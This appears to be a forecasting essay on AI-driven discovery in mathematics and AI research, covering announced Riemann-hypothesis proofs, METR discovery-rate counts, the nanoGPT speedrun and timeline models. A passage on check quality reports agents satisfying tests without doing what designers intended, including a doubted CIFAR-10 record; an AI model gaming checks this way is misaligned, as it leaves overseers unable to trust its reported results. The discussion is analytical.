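On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results among them and singles out the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a margin of some fixed width along the right-hand edge of the critical strip contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region that keeps getting thinner farther up the strip.

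A fixed margin is valuable because it limits how far the primes can deviate from their expected distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that all zeros have a horizontal coordinate of at most 0.99. The error in the predicted number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is then at most about 10⁹⁹⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this bound to about 10⁵⁰⁰. The weaker statement is still enough for most of what mathematicians wanted from the stronger one, according to Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University.

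The proof uses hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and some of those ideas were techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

This is the most useful case for forecasters, because experts had in effect predicted a novelty bottleneck and were wrong. In Wiggins's terms, they had diagnosed conceptual uninspiration when the problem was generative uninspiration. The field's existing concepts were enough to prove the result, but nobody's search had found the proof. The case shows that experts can be badly wrong about a bottleneck in their field, even in an old and carefully studied subject, though it does not show that other predicted bottlenecks are false.

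Another part of the release followed a recent human breakthrough on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space one needs to turn a needle in many directions. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the standard three-dimensional version, and Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for that proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that OpenAI's manuscripts included proofs in two further settings, one of them four-dimensional. The three-dimensional proof had already shown that progress on the conjecture was possible, so the AI proofs are weaker evidence of how a model would do in an area where nobody had made progress.

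### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted them.

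*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument down into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate is that, on certain long stretches of x, a combination of weighted sums over the primes up to x never exceeds x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be any small positive number.

For the first step, suppose there were a zero with horizontal coordinate 0.6, to the right of the middle line. It would add a wave to the sums whose height grows like x^0.6. If we choose ε so that the ceiling is x^0.59, the wave eventually exceeds the ceiling, which contradicts the estimate. A smaller ε excludes zeros closer to the line, so no zero can lie to the right of it. By a symmetry of the zeta function, every zero on the left has a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

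The new mathematics is in the estimate, which builds on a proof by Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes 20 times at each point, there can be at most 50 points.

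Mathematicians detect repeated vanishing, or multiplicity, with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. They considered chaining theta lifts, existing operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, so that each lift would imitate some multiplicity. For a prime sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

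Alpöge chose the problem, and his approach was to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting. He guided Claude to a comparable situation for the real problem, and says that Claude then far outpaced him. His published timeline starts with a result about a "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI's October release, so a discovery by one company's AI became a starting point for another's within six weeks.

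It is harder to say whether a new concept came out of this, because mathematicians are still trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean code instead. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the central arithmetic bound. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original proof, at 17 million lines, was more than 200 times as long, so most of its length was not evidence of conceptual depth.

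### Grading the four main results

The four questions proposed earlier for grading novelty allow a rough comparison:

| Question | Unit distance | 67.2% of zeros | Quasi-Riemann | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the parts | Large: plane geometry and algebraic number theory | Small: two lines of work on the same function | Probably small: known techniques in number theory | Large: Stepanov's method, theta lifts and several other theories |
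| New concepts | None | None | None | One candidate: long chains of theta lifts in place of multiplicity |
| Assumptions dropped | That Erdős was right | None | That a proof needed new concepts | Perhaps that whole numbers have no usable substitute for multiplicity |
| Later work that depends on it | Improvements within weeks | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Shorter versions within days, otherwise too early to tell |

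The candidate in the last column fails the test for a new concept if the test is read strictly, because "a chain of theta lifts" is a short phrase in the old vocabulary. But Holtz already states the missing bound in terms of iterated theta lifts, so later statements seem to depend on the idea. If number theorists start using such chains on unrelated problems, changing the grade would be reasonable. Until then, the proof looks more like what Wiggins called a T-transformation, a new way to search a space whose rules stay the same.

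Mathematicians' descriptions differ more in tone than in substance. Dunn, Tao and Tsimerman all describe a model applying known methods further, or in a stranger area, than people had. Alpöge writes of "simple, new" ideas and calls one of the ideas in the simpler setting shocking. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, which astonished professional Go players when a Google DeepMind program played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The comparison is a good one, but Move 37 was exploratory in Boden's sense, because it was legal under the rules of Go and people had failed to consider it.

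Pagel expects the 17 million lines to contain new links between areas of mathematics, or even new techniques, but says that nobody knows where they are. This matters for the classification because a concept that nobody has extracted can't yet change how researchers in a field think, although another AI system might be able to use it without any person understanding it.

### Solving problems and posing them

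People had posed all of these questions before a model started work on them, so the results are weaker evidence about transformation than their fame suggests. A well-posed conjecture already contains the concepts needed to state it and a standard for success, and a transformational idea may have to supply both.

Solving a problem can still produce new concepts, as when Galois developed groups while working on an old question about equations. But the problem doesn't determine whether this happens. In the 1940s, André Weil rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to prove the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's later method proved much the same result with little more than polynomials. If Stepanov had come first, mathematicians would have had the theorem without the new foundations, which turned out to be useful for much else.

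AI may often take the Stepanov route, because checking a proof in Lean gives no extra reward for building a general theory. A forecaster should therefore expect models to solve some problems that people thought needed new concepts, and to produce fewer concepts than people would have. That is fine if the research being forecast consists of well-posed problems, but worse if the field needs the concepts to decide what to work on next.

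Models show some small signs of choosing their own questions. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude ended up with a theorem about the proportion of zeros. But mathematicians had been raising that proportion for decades, so Claude moved from one known problem to another.

A more interesting case comes from physics. Pagel reports that in November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A successful theory of this kind could well be transformational. However, a proof checker can't determine whether the theory describes the world, and it will be difficult to separate the model's ideas from Chandrasekaran's.

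### Missing failures

The published results are also a biased sample. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The 377 results therefore represent a success rate of roughly 9%. Companies seldom publish even this much about their failures, and a list of solved problems doesn't show what solving the others would require.

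Suppose that 200 of the 4,000 problems required a new concept, and that the model solved 10% of the others. If it could never produce a new concept, it would solve 380 problems, all by recombination. If it could do so for 1% of the hard cases, it would solve 382, and the two extra papers would be easy to miss. Pagel describes the hundreds of results that OpenAI released during the year as mostly unintelligible to humans, and says that just under half came with Lean proofs. The fact that nearly all known successes are combinatorial is therefore only weak evidence that models *cannot* transform a field, though it does suggest that they rarely do so when given a problem and a single prompt.

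There may also be a bias in the other direction. METR's note covers only public discoveries and points out that companies may be keeping some private.

### Disputes over credit

Judging what an AI added requires knowing what people had already done, which is often disputed. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof on behalf of a committee of five outside experts, but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. Someone who read only the announcement would have overestimated the proof's novelty.

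The dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, concerns the choice of method. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the equations sometimes "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, the research taste behind the model's proof came from people.

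Even when a person is known to have helped, it can be hard to tell how much they contributed. In December 2026 Radar Digital reported that a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups. The conjecture dates from the 1980s, so neither the agents nor Pagano posed it. But "guidance" could mean anything from choosing among the agents' proposals to giving them the main idea.

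Qi Guo has proposed settling such cases by crediting humans only with what AI cannot reproduce. One could apply this to the Riemann hypothesis by giving Claude the statement without Alpöge's approach and seeing whether it still found a proof. This would require a model that had not been trained on the published proof, as in the historical experiments with general relativity. One failed run would not be enough to show that Claude needed Alpöge's approach, since the first 650 ideas in August also failed.

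This seems harsh as a rule for giving people credit, because a mathematician's contribution would shrink each time a company released a better model, even though the mathematician had done nothing differently. But that is an advantage for forecasting, because the subtraction leaves only the part of the work that still needs a person. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show how fast that part is shrinking.

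## Comparing discovery rates across fields

A single proof doesn't show whether discoveries arrive faster than they used to. People solved famous problems before language models existed, and a company that announces one success may have had nine failures. One way around this is to count every discovery of a given kind each year. If AI matters much to a field, the count should start to rise faster, whoever gets the credit.

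### What METR found in August 2026

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush made such counts for METR's note on discovery rates. They gathered all the long series they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and the researchers audited it but expected some mistakes to remain.

They found that the discovery rate rose sharply for software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit), probably rose somewhat in mathematics, and did not clearly rise in algorithm optimisation.

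| Series | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year, 2019–2025 | 3 by August, one of them half a problem |
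| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of a change |

If the same pace continued all year, cURL would end 2026 with about 75 vulnerabilities, roughly eight times its 2025 figure, and OpenSSL with about 65, roughly eleven times its 2025 figure. The flaws in cURL were also more serious on average than the year before, although those credited to AI were more often minor (12 of 15) than the rest (10 of 21). According to one firm that tracks exploitation, the number of flaws known to have been exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed grew by 45%.

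The mathematical series are harder to interpret. AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of papers can rise without more discoveries. Lists of open problems are a better measure because somebody chose the problems in advance, but most lists are so short that two or three solutions change the rate. Erdős's list is long enough, but Cunningham and Rush had to guess each solution's date from the year of the paper cited for it, which the list's maintainer had warned against. That series also rises in 2024, and they have no good explanation for the rise.

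Cunningham and Rush examined seven data series on optimisation. Stockfish has gained about 675 rating points since 2013, but a language model is credited in only one change to its main code, which made the program 0.6% faster. The best proved exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, in six steps all made by people. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of acceleration puzzling, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on almost all the problems they tried, using a simple model at trivial cost.

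### Why the fields might differ

METR's researchers offer four possible explanations. People may have spent far more on AI to search for vulnerabilities than on anything else; Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in use of its Mythos Preview model to find and fix them. Some fields may be harder for language models because developers train them less on those tasks or because of the nature of the problems. Discoverers in some fields may keep their results private. Or the fields with fast growth may simply have better records.

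Privacy is the explanation that should worry forecasters most, because AI companies have an obvious reason not to publish cheaper ways to train models. They may also limit what outsiders can find. METR quotes Anthropic's statement that it made the public Claude Fable 5 less effective at some frontier AI development tasks. Algorithmic progress could therefore be rapid inside the companies even if the public record is flat, and other evidence would be needed to show it.

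The finding about mathematics is already out of date. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from the lists METR examined, other than Erdős's. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, along with half of the Yang–Mills problem. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's list from 1900, Smale's from 1998 and the Millennium Prize list from 2000. Up to August 2026, mathematicians had resolved one of the seven Millennium problems. Nobody has updated all of METR's series, but there is no longer serious doubt that discovery in mathematics has accelerated.

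### The apple-picking model

AI could set records in a field without speeding it up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, April 2026) shows how this can happen by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. In the model, people pick slowly but can reach every apple, while AI agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower ones.

Let L be the share of improvements that agents can reach. Let xA and xH be the amounts spent on agents and on people, and rA and rH the rates at which each finds improvements that nobody has picked yet. The share still on the tree is then

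Remaining = L e^(−rH xH − rA xA) + (1 − L) e^(−rH xH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people pick.

Suppose that L = 0.6, rA = 5 and rH = 1. At the start, agents pick apples at a rate of 0.6 × 5 = 3 per unit of spending and people at a rate of 1, so a research manager should use agents first. Their rate falls as the low apples run out, and it equals the human rate when

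xA = (1/rA) ln[L(rA − rH) / ((1 − L) rH)] = (1/5) ln 6 ≈ 0.36

By then the agents have picked five-sixths of the apples they can reach. Half of the tree's apples remain, with a tenth of the tree's total low down and four-tenths high up. Agents and people would both now pick at a rate of 0.5, and after this point people are better value. If the manager spent another 0.36 on agents anyway, the share remaining would fall only from 50% to about 42%, so running an agent twice doesn't give twice the progress.

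People working alone would have needed to spend 0.69 to pick half the apples, so the agents saved about 0.33, but only once. In the model, people pick a fixed fraction of the remaining apples for each unit of spending, so the next halving costs 0.69, as it would have without agents.

A better AI model with a larger L brings another jump. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blend together in practice, because companies release models often and each human discovery may give agents something new to work on. People also use AI as an assistant, which the apple-picking model leaves out. A smooth acceleration therefore wouldn't show that the apple-picking model is wrong. To test it, a forecaster would have to check whether progress slows when no new AI models appear.

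Research on AI itself could be different, because its discoveries can improve the agents that make later ones. Cunningham and Shetty extend the model so that each generation's reach, or the difficulty of the discoveries it can make, depends on the improvements found so far. The process sustains itself without people if a small increase in reach exposes enough improvements to give the next generation a larger increase. Suppose human reach is 1 and one generation gains 0.10. If each gain produces another 0.8 times as large, the gains are 0.10, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, shrinking toward zero and adding up to 0.5. If each gain produces another 1.2 times as large, the gains keep growing until agents reach a level of difficulty where improvements are scarcer. The outcome depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered. Cunningham and Shetty don't estimate that number, and they present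 this part of their work as a proof of concept.

An apple's height in the model represents how hard an improvement is for an agent to make, so the high apples aren't necessarily transformational ideas. An improvement might be out of reach because it needs a new concept, or because testing it takes six months.

Cunningham and Shetty quote a similar comparison by Terence Tao. He called AI tools "jumping machines that can jump two meters in the air" in a mountain range, where they clear the lowest walls. He also thought they were very bad at partial progress, because they either solve a problem or fail, while people climb in stages and leave markers for others. At the time, AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, and about six hundred remained unsolved.

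Both halves of Tao's comparison now look dated. Claude's theorem about two thirds of the zeta function's zeros was partial progress of the kind Tao had in mind, and nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was an easy problem. Either AI systems became much more capable within months, or some problems that looked hard to people were never hard for AI systems. The apple-picking model fits both explanations equally well, which is a weakness. To test it, somebody would have to rate the difficulty of problems before the agents start working on them.

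### Deep and shallow records in the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun comes closest to providing such ratings. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of text prediction on eight graphics processors, and whoever does it fastest holds the record. METR (2026) studied the first 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 90 seconds in March 2026. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher graded each record from "shallow" to "breakthrough" and noted whether contestants had invented the idea behind it, adapted it or imported it unchanged.

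Muon, an optimiser, is the example of a breakthrough. An optimiser is the part of a training program that adjusts the model's numbers after each batch of text, and Muon reshapes each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. It cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers later used it to train models thousands of times larger, including Kimi K2.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. One system, from the company Hiverge, replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another, Locus, combined two operations to avoid storing an intermediate result and saved about 0.9%. METR rated none of the four as deep, though one of the systems, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

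Comparing 21% with 1% exaggerates the difference, because Muon was only the third record and there was much more left to improve. A fairer comparison is with human records from around the same time as the AI records. According to the history in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), two human inventions from early 2026 that METR rated as deep saved 3.1% and 5.3%. But most human records of that period also saved about 1%, and METR concluded that four AI records were too few to show whether AI has fewer deep ideas or whether deep ideas are rare. In the similar CIFAR-10 image-recognition contest, a system from Hiverge cut the record by about 23%.

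The speedrun also gives a base rate for a research field where almost every successful step is visible. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas only 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31. Most of the progress therefore came from ideas that people already had. But only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants needed more inventions once they had used up the ideas they could borrow, so a base rate of invention from a field's early years may be too low for its later years.

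### Newer attempts by agents

In July METR (2026) reported six expensive attempts by agents to improve on the record of 85.56 seconds. METR wanted to find the agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve as much as agents. In the worked example above, this budget is about 0.9, and with it agents alone or people alone would leave about 41% of the apples. METR estimated that people need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, and put the agents' horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then levelled off, as the apple-picking model predicts.

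The company Prime Intellect used another track of the contest, in which agents may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat the human record of 2,990 steps, with Claude reaching 2,930. Both models combined and tuned known methods, many of which people had posted online during the experiment.

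In an earlier phase of the same experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so that the agents could not simply recombine what was already public. Neither agent improved on the baseline under this rule.

This is one of the few experiments that change the kind of novelty allowed while keeping the same test of success, and its result supports the pessimists. But no human team worked under the same rule, and humans may also do poorly under it, since human inventors recombine existing ideas too. Muon itself relies on a decades-old numerical method.

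By August the agents were much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was by then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all found the same winning ideas. The best ones ran better experiments. They retested promising results before giving up on them, removed parts that no longer helped, and tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. The agents' research taste, in the sense of learning from results, improved a great deal without any apparent change in the kind of ideas they produced.

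The biggest recent advance came after METR's August note. The record in the main contest fell from 67.56 seconds to 39.9, and in October Herman Brunborg cut it to 6.7. His cut was proportionally larger than that of all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. Brunborg used the computer's processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words or word pieces follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

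Brunborg presents the record as his own work, so it is not evidence of what AI agents can do alone. But it does change what forecasters can infer from the speedrun. METR had chosen the contest partly because progress was regular, and a tenfold improvement in two steps breaks that pattern. The idea combines old parts, since tables of word sequences long predate neural networks, but it drops an assumption contestants had mostly worked under, that a model must learn everything it needs during the timed run. If contestants who set nearly 100 records and agents that ran thousands of experiments missed an improvement this large, it is hard to trust anyone's estimate of how many remain.

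### Ease of checking as a rival explanation

Agents might do better in some fields than in others because answers there are easier to check, whatever kind of novelty those answers have. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. A model trained on human judgement learns to answer about as well as an expert but rarely better, because people decide which answers are good. A model trained against a verifier is rewarded for a correct answer even if no expert would have thought of it, so it can go beyond what people know. It can also use far more computing power, since a billion more words of reasoning may solve an open problem but won't improve a summary of what experts already think.

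The timing fits. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why models that had memorised almost everything had not made a single discovery, as far as he knew. Training against verifiers became much more common around then, and announcements of discoveries followed. Those models had learned from much the same human writing as before, so a sceptic who blamed their failure on that writing would have to explain the change. (Bigger models and better tools for agents are other possible causes, and nobody has separated them.)

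Cunningham also points out that new knowledge is worth most to whoever has it exclusively. He expects AI companies to use their discoveries in-house or license them, which would make METR's worry about unpublished results more serious over time.

Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment of March 2026 shows how quick tests can make up for a low success rate. An agent spent about two days trying to improve the training of a small language model, with about five minutes for each test. Of the roughly 700 changes it tried, about 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but that this was not yet novel, ground-breaking research. The same 97% failure rate would make a researcher of little use in a field where each test took a month.

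However, ease of checking doesn't explain the differences METR found. Cunningham and Rush note that nobody can judge most scientists' work with a single number, and that where such a number exists, checking is usually easy. Their series therefore come almost entirely from fields with good checks. Algorithm speed is among the easiest things to measure (a record run in the CIFAR-10 contest takes about two seconds), but they saw the least acceleration there.

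The kind of novelty doesn't explain the differences well either. Most new vulnerabilities are familiar kinds of mistake in code that nobody had examined closely enough, and most speed records are adjustments to familiar methods, so both are exploratory. A more likely explanation is that vulnerability research had far more easy targets left, which are the low apples in the apple-picking model. Somebody looking for vulnerabilities succeeds by finding any flaw in a huge amount of code, whereas a new speed record has to beat the best result from years of attempts.

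The structure of the problem may matter too. Cunningham's draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* distinguishes fields where past results help predict new ones from fields where each trial is independent. Intelligence helps a lot with protein folding, which has a hidden regularity, but little with discovering new species, because somebody has to go and look. An easy check is useful in both kinds of field, but a smarter model can reduce the number of tests needed only in the first.

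Checks also vary in quality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were fooled by random variation in the speedrun, and agents can satisfy a test without doing what its designers wanted. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to have frontier models beat the CIFAR-10 record. METR lists a time of 1.828 seconds achieved with Fable as unacknowledged, and notes doubts about whether it did what the test's designers wanted. As agents get better at finding loopholes, tests that worked for people may not be strict enough for agents.

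Testing whether checking or novelty matters more requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's experiments on research ideas come close to varying only checking. The AI's ideas lost their lead over human ideas once people carried them out, so even ideas that stay within a field's rules do worse when checking is slow. Prime Intellect's novelty rule changed how much novelty was required and left checking fixed. The agents had a quick, reliable test and still failed once they had to find something new.

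Both obstacles therefore seem real, but the evidence is stronger for checking, which has a clear mechanism and fits the timing of AI's discoveries. The case for novelty as a separate obstacle, at least in the speedrun, depends on one short experiment with models that Fable 5 had far surpassed three months later. Repeating the experiment with current models, and with a human team under the same rule, would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI research. If the agents still found nothing while the people did, a forecaster would have good reason to expect a novelty bottleneck even in fields where every answer is easy to check.

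## Entering novelty into a timeline model

A forecaster who suspects a novelty bottleneck still has to work out how much it delays automated research. The bottleneck could slow down part of the work, put some improvements out of the agents' reach, hold back their research taste, or make everyone wait for a new paradigm. Each possibility needs a different formula, and the choice of formula can change a forecast more than the numbers that go into it. (The numbers below are illustrations, except where they come from a named source.)

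### A share of the work that stays slow

Suppose that people have done all the work in a research programme so far, and that they spent a share s of their time on steps that need transformational ideas. AI now makes those steps b times faster and all the other steps a times faster. If the programme needs both kinds of step in fixed proportions, its overall speed is

Speed = 1 / ((1 − s)/a + s/b)

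Suppose AI makes ordinary work ten times as fast (a = 10) but doesn't speed up transformational work (b = 1). If transformational work takes up 10% of research time (s = 0.1), ten years of research shrink to 1.9 years, with 0.9 years of ordinary work and one year of transformational work. Research is then 5.3 times as fast overall. If the share is 30% (s = 0.3), the same research takes 0.7 years plus three years, and the overall speedup is only 2.7 times.

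Timeline models already use an extreme version of this formula. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that AI takes negligible time on the tasks it can do. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, human labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a factor between 1.33 and 2.

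The formula assumes that no amount of ordinary work can make up for a missing transformational idea. But sometimes it can, as with the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. If the two kinds of work can fully replace each other, the overall speed is simply the average, (1 − s)a + sb, which comes to 9.1 and 7.3 in the two cases. (A manager who could also move everyone off the slow work would get the full factor of 10.)

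With a = 10, the choice between these assumptions matters about as much as the choice between the two values of s. As AI gets faster at ordinary work, the assumption comes to matter far more:

| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, a = 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixed proportions, a = 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Full replacement, a = 10 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Full replacement, a = 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

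Under fixed proportions, the speed cannot exceed b/s however fast the ordinary work becomes, while under full replacement it has no limit. Two forecasters who agree that 10% of research needs transformational ideas could therefore disagree by a factor of 90 about how fast research will go.

Real research is probably somewhere in between. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, covers much of the range with a single negative number, θ, which sets how badly slow tasks hold up the rest. As θ falls towards minus infinity, his result for progress per dollar approaches the fixed-proportions formula. At θ = −1 the bottleneck is milder, because a research manager can partly compensate by moving money to the slow tasks. The limit is then 1/s² instead of 1/s, so infinitely productive AI would make research 100 times faster if s = 0.1 and 11 times faster if s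 = 0.3.

Jones also proves that if AI gets 1% better at the tasks it already does, progress speeds up by 1% multiplied by AI's share of research spending. In the fixed-proportions case with s = 0.1 and a = 10, AI's share is 0.09/0.19, or 47%, so a 1% improvement speeds up progress by about half a percent. At a = 1,000, the share is below 1% and further improvement of the same kind has almost no effect. If a novelty bottleneck is close, spending should shift towards whatever AI cannot do, and a forecaster can look for that shift in company accounts.

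θ itself is much harder to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far computing power and human labour can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the findings as inconclusive. A similar estimate for the two kinds of novelty seems a long way off, because companies keep records of chips and staff but not of which hours went on transformational ideas.

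Cunningham and colleagues also show that a bottleneck can be hard to see at first. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute use tenfold reduces the total from 1 to 0.55, which makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. A thousandfold cut raises that figure only to 2.0. An observer would see a "growth spurt" and then a stall, so one very fast year is compatible with a bottleneck that has not yet begun to limit progress. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing the basic architecture.

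### A ceiling on what agents can reach

In the formula above, AI does not speed up the slow work but permanently speeds up everything else. The apple-picking model limits AI more in one respect, because agents contribute nothing further once they have found all the improvements within their reach, which are a share L of the total. If the improvements beyond their reach are the ones that need new concepts, novelty enters the model through L, which is then the share of improvements that need no new concepts.

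Suppose that a milestone requires a share m of all the improvements, and that agents have already found everything they can reach. The work left for people is

Human work left = ln((1 − L)/(1 − m))

as long as L is below m, and zero otherwise. Let m = 0.8. People without any agents would have had to do 1.61 units of work.

| Share agents can reach | Human work left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.25 | 22% |
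| 0.60 | 0.69 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 86% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 100% |

Each rise in L brings the milestone closer, but research still needs people until the last step. A forecaster who expects L to rise by 0.05 a year from 0.6 would predict full automation in four years. A second forecaster, who expects novelty to stop the rise at 0.75, would predict that full automation never happens, even though agents would by then save people 86% of the work. Both would see the same evidence for the first three years.

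The ceiling probably differs between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty draw pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, as a tree with most of its apples near the top. Testing an idea at full scale there is slow and expensive, so it takes hard thought beforehand. They think agents can reach much more in areas such as prompting, where tests are cheap. Their estimates were rough. In April 2026 they valued the agents' contribution to well-studied problems at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

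### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed current timeline model, and its term for research taste comes closest to representing novelty. The model has three stages.

The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The original version dated this by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, then correcting it for slower growth in computing power and staff, the help that AI gives its own developers, and the possibility that the trend curves upwards. The forecasters reason that a straight line cannot continue for ever, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how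 much AI speeds up their programmers.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast taste improves after that, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress. In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives.

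The same equations run through all three stages. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company gets through, which the model calls throughput. Then

Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research effort makes the software more efficient, more efficient software makes the next AI more capable, and a more capable AI has better research taste and codes faster. But each further gain in efficiency is harder to find.

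To put numbers on taste, the modellers gave the median researcher at a leading company a taste of 1. They set a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7. That means the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. In between, every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, so for someone z standard deviations above the median

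Taste = 3.7^(z/3.1)

One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations on the same scale each time its effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) doubles.

Suppose automated coding triples throughput. If taste stays at the human median, research effort also triples. It rises by a factor of 11 with the taste of a top researcher, and by a factor of 38 with an AI whose taste is six standard deviations above the median. A forecaster who thinks AI will learn to judge ordinary experiments but not transformational ones could enter this as a cap on z. With a cap of one standard deviation, research effort would rise by at most a factor of 4.6.

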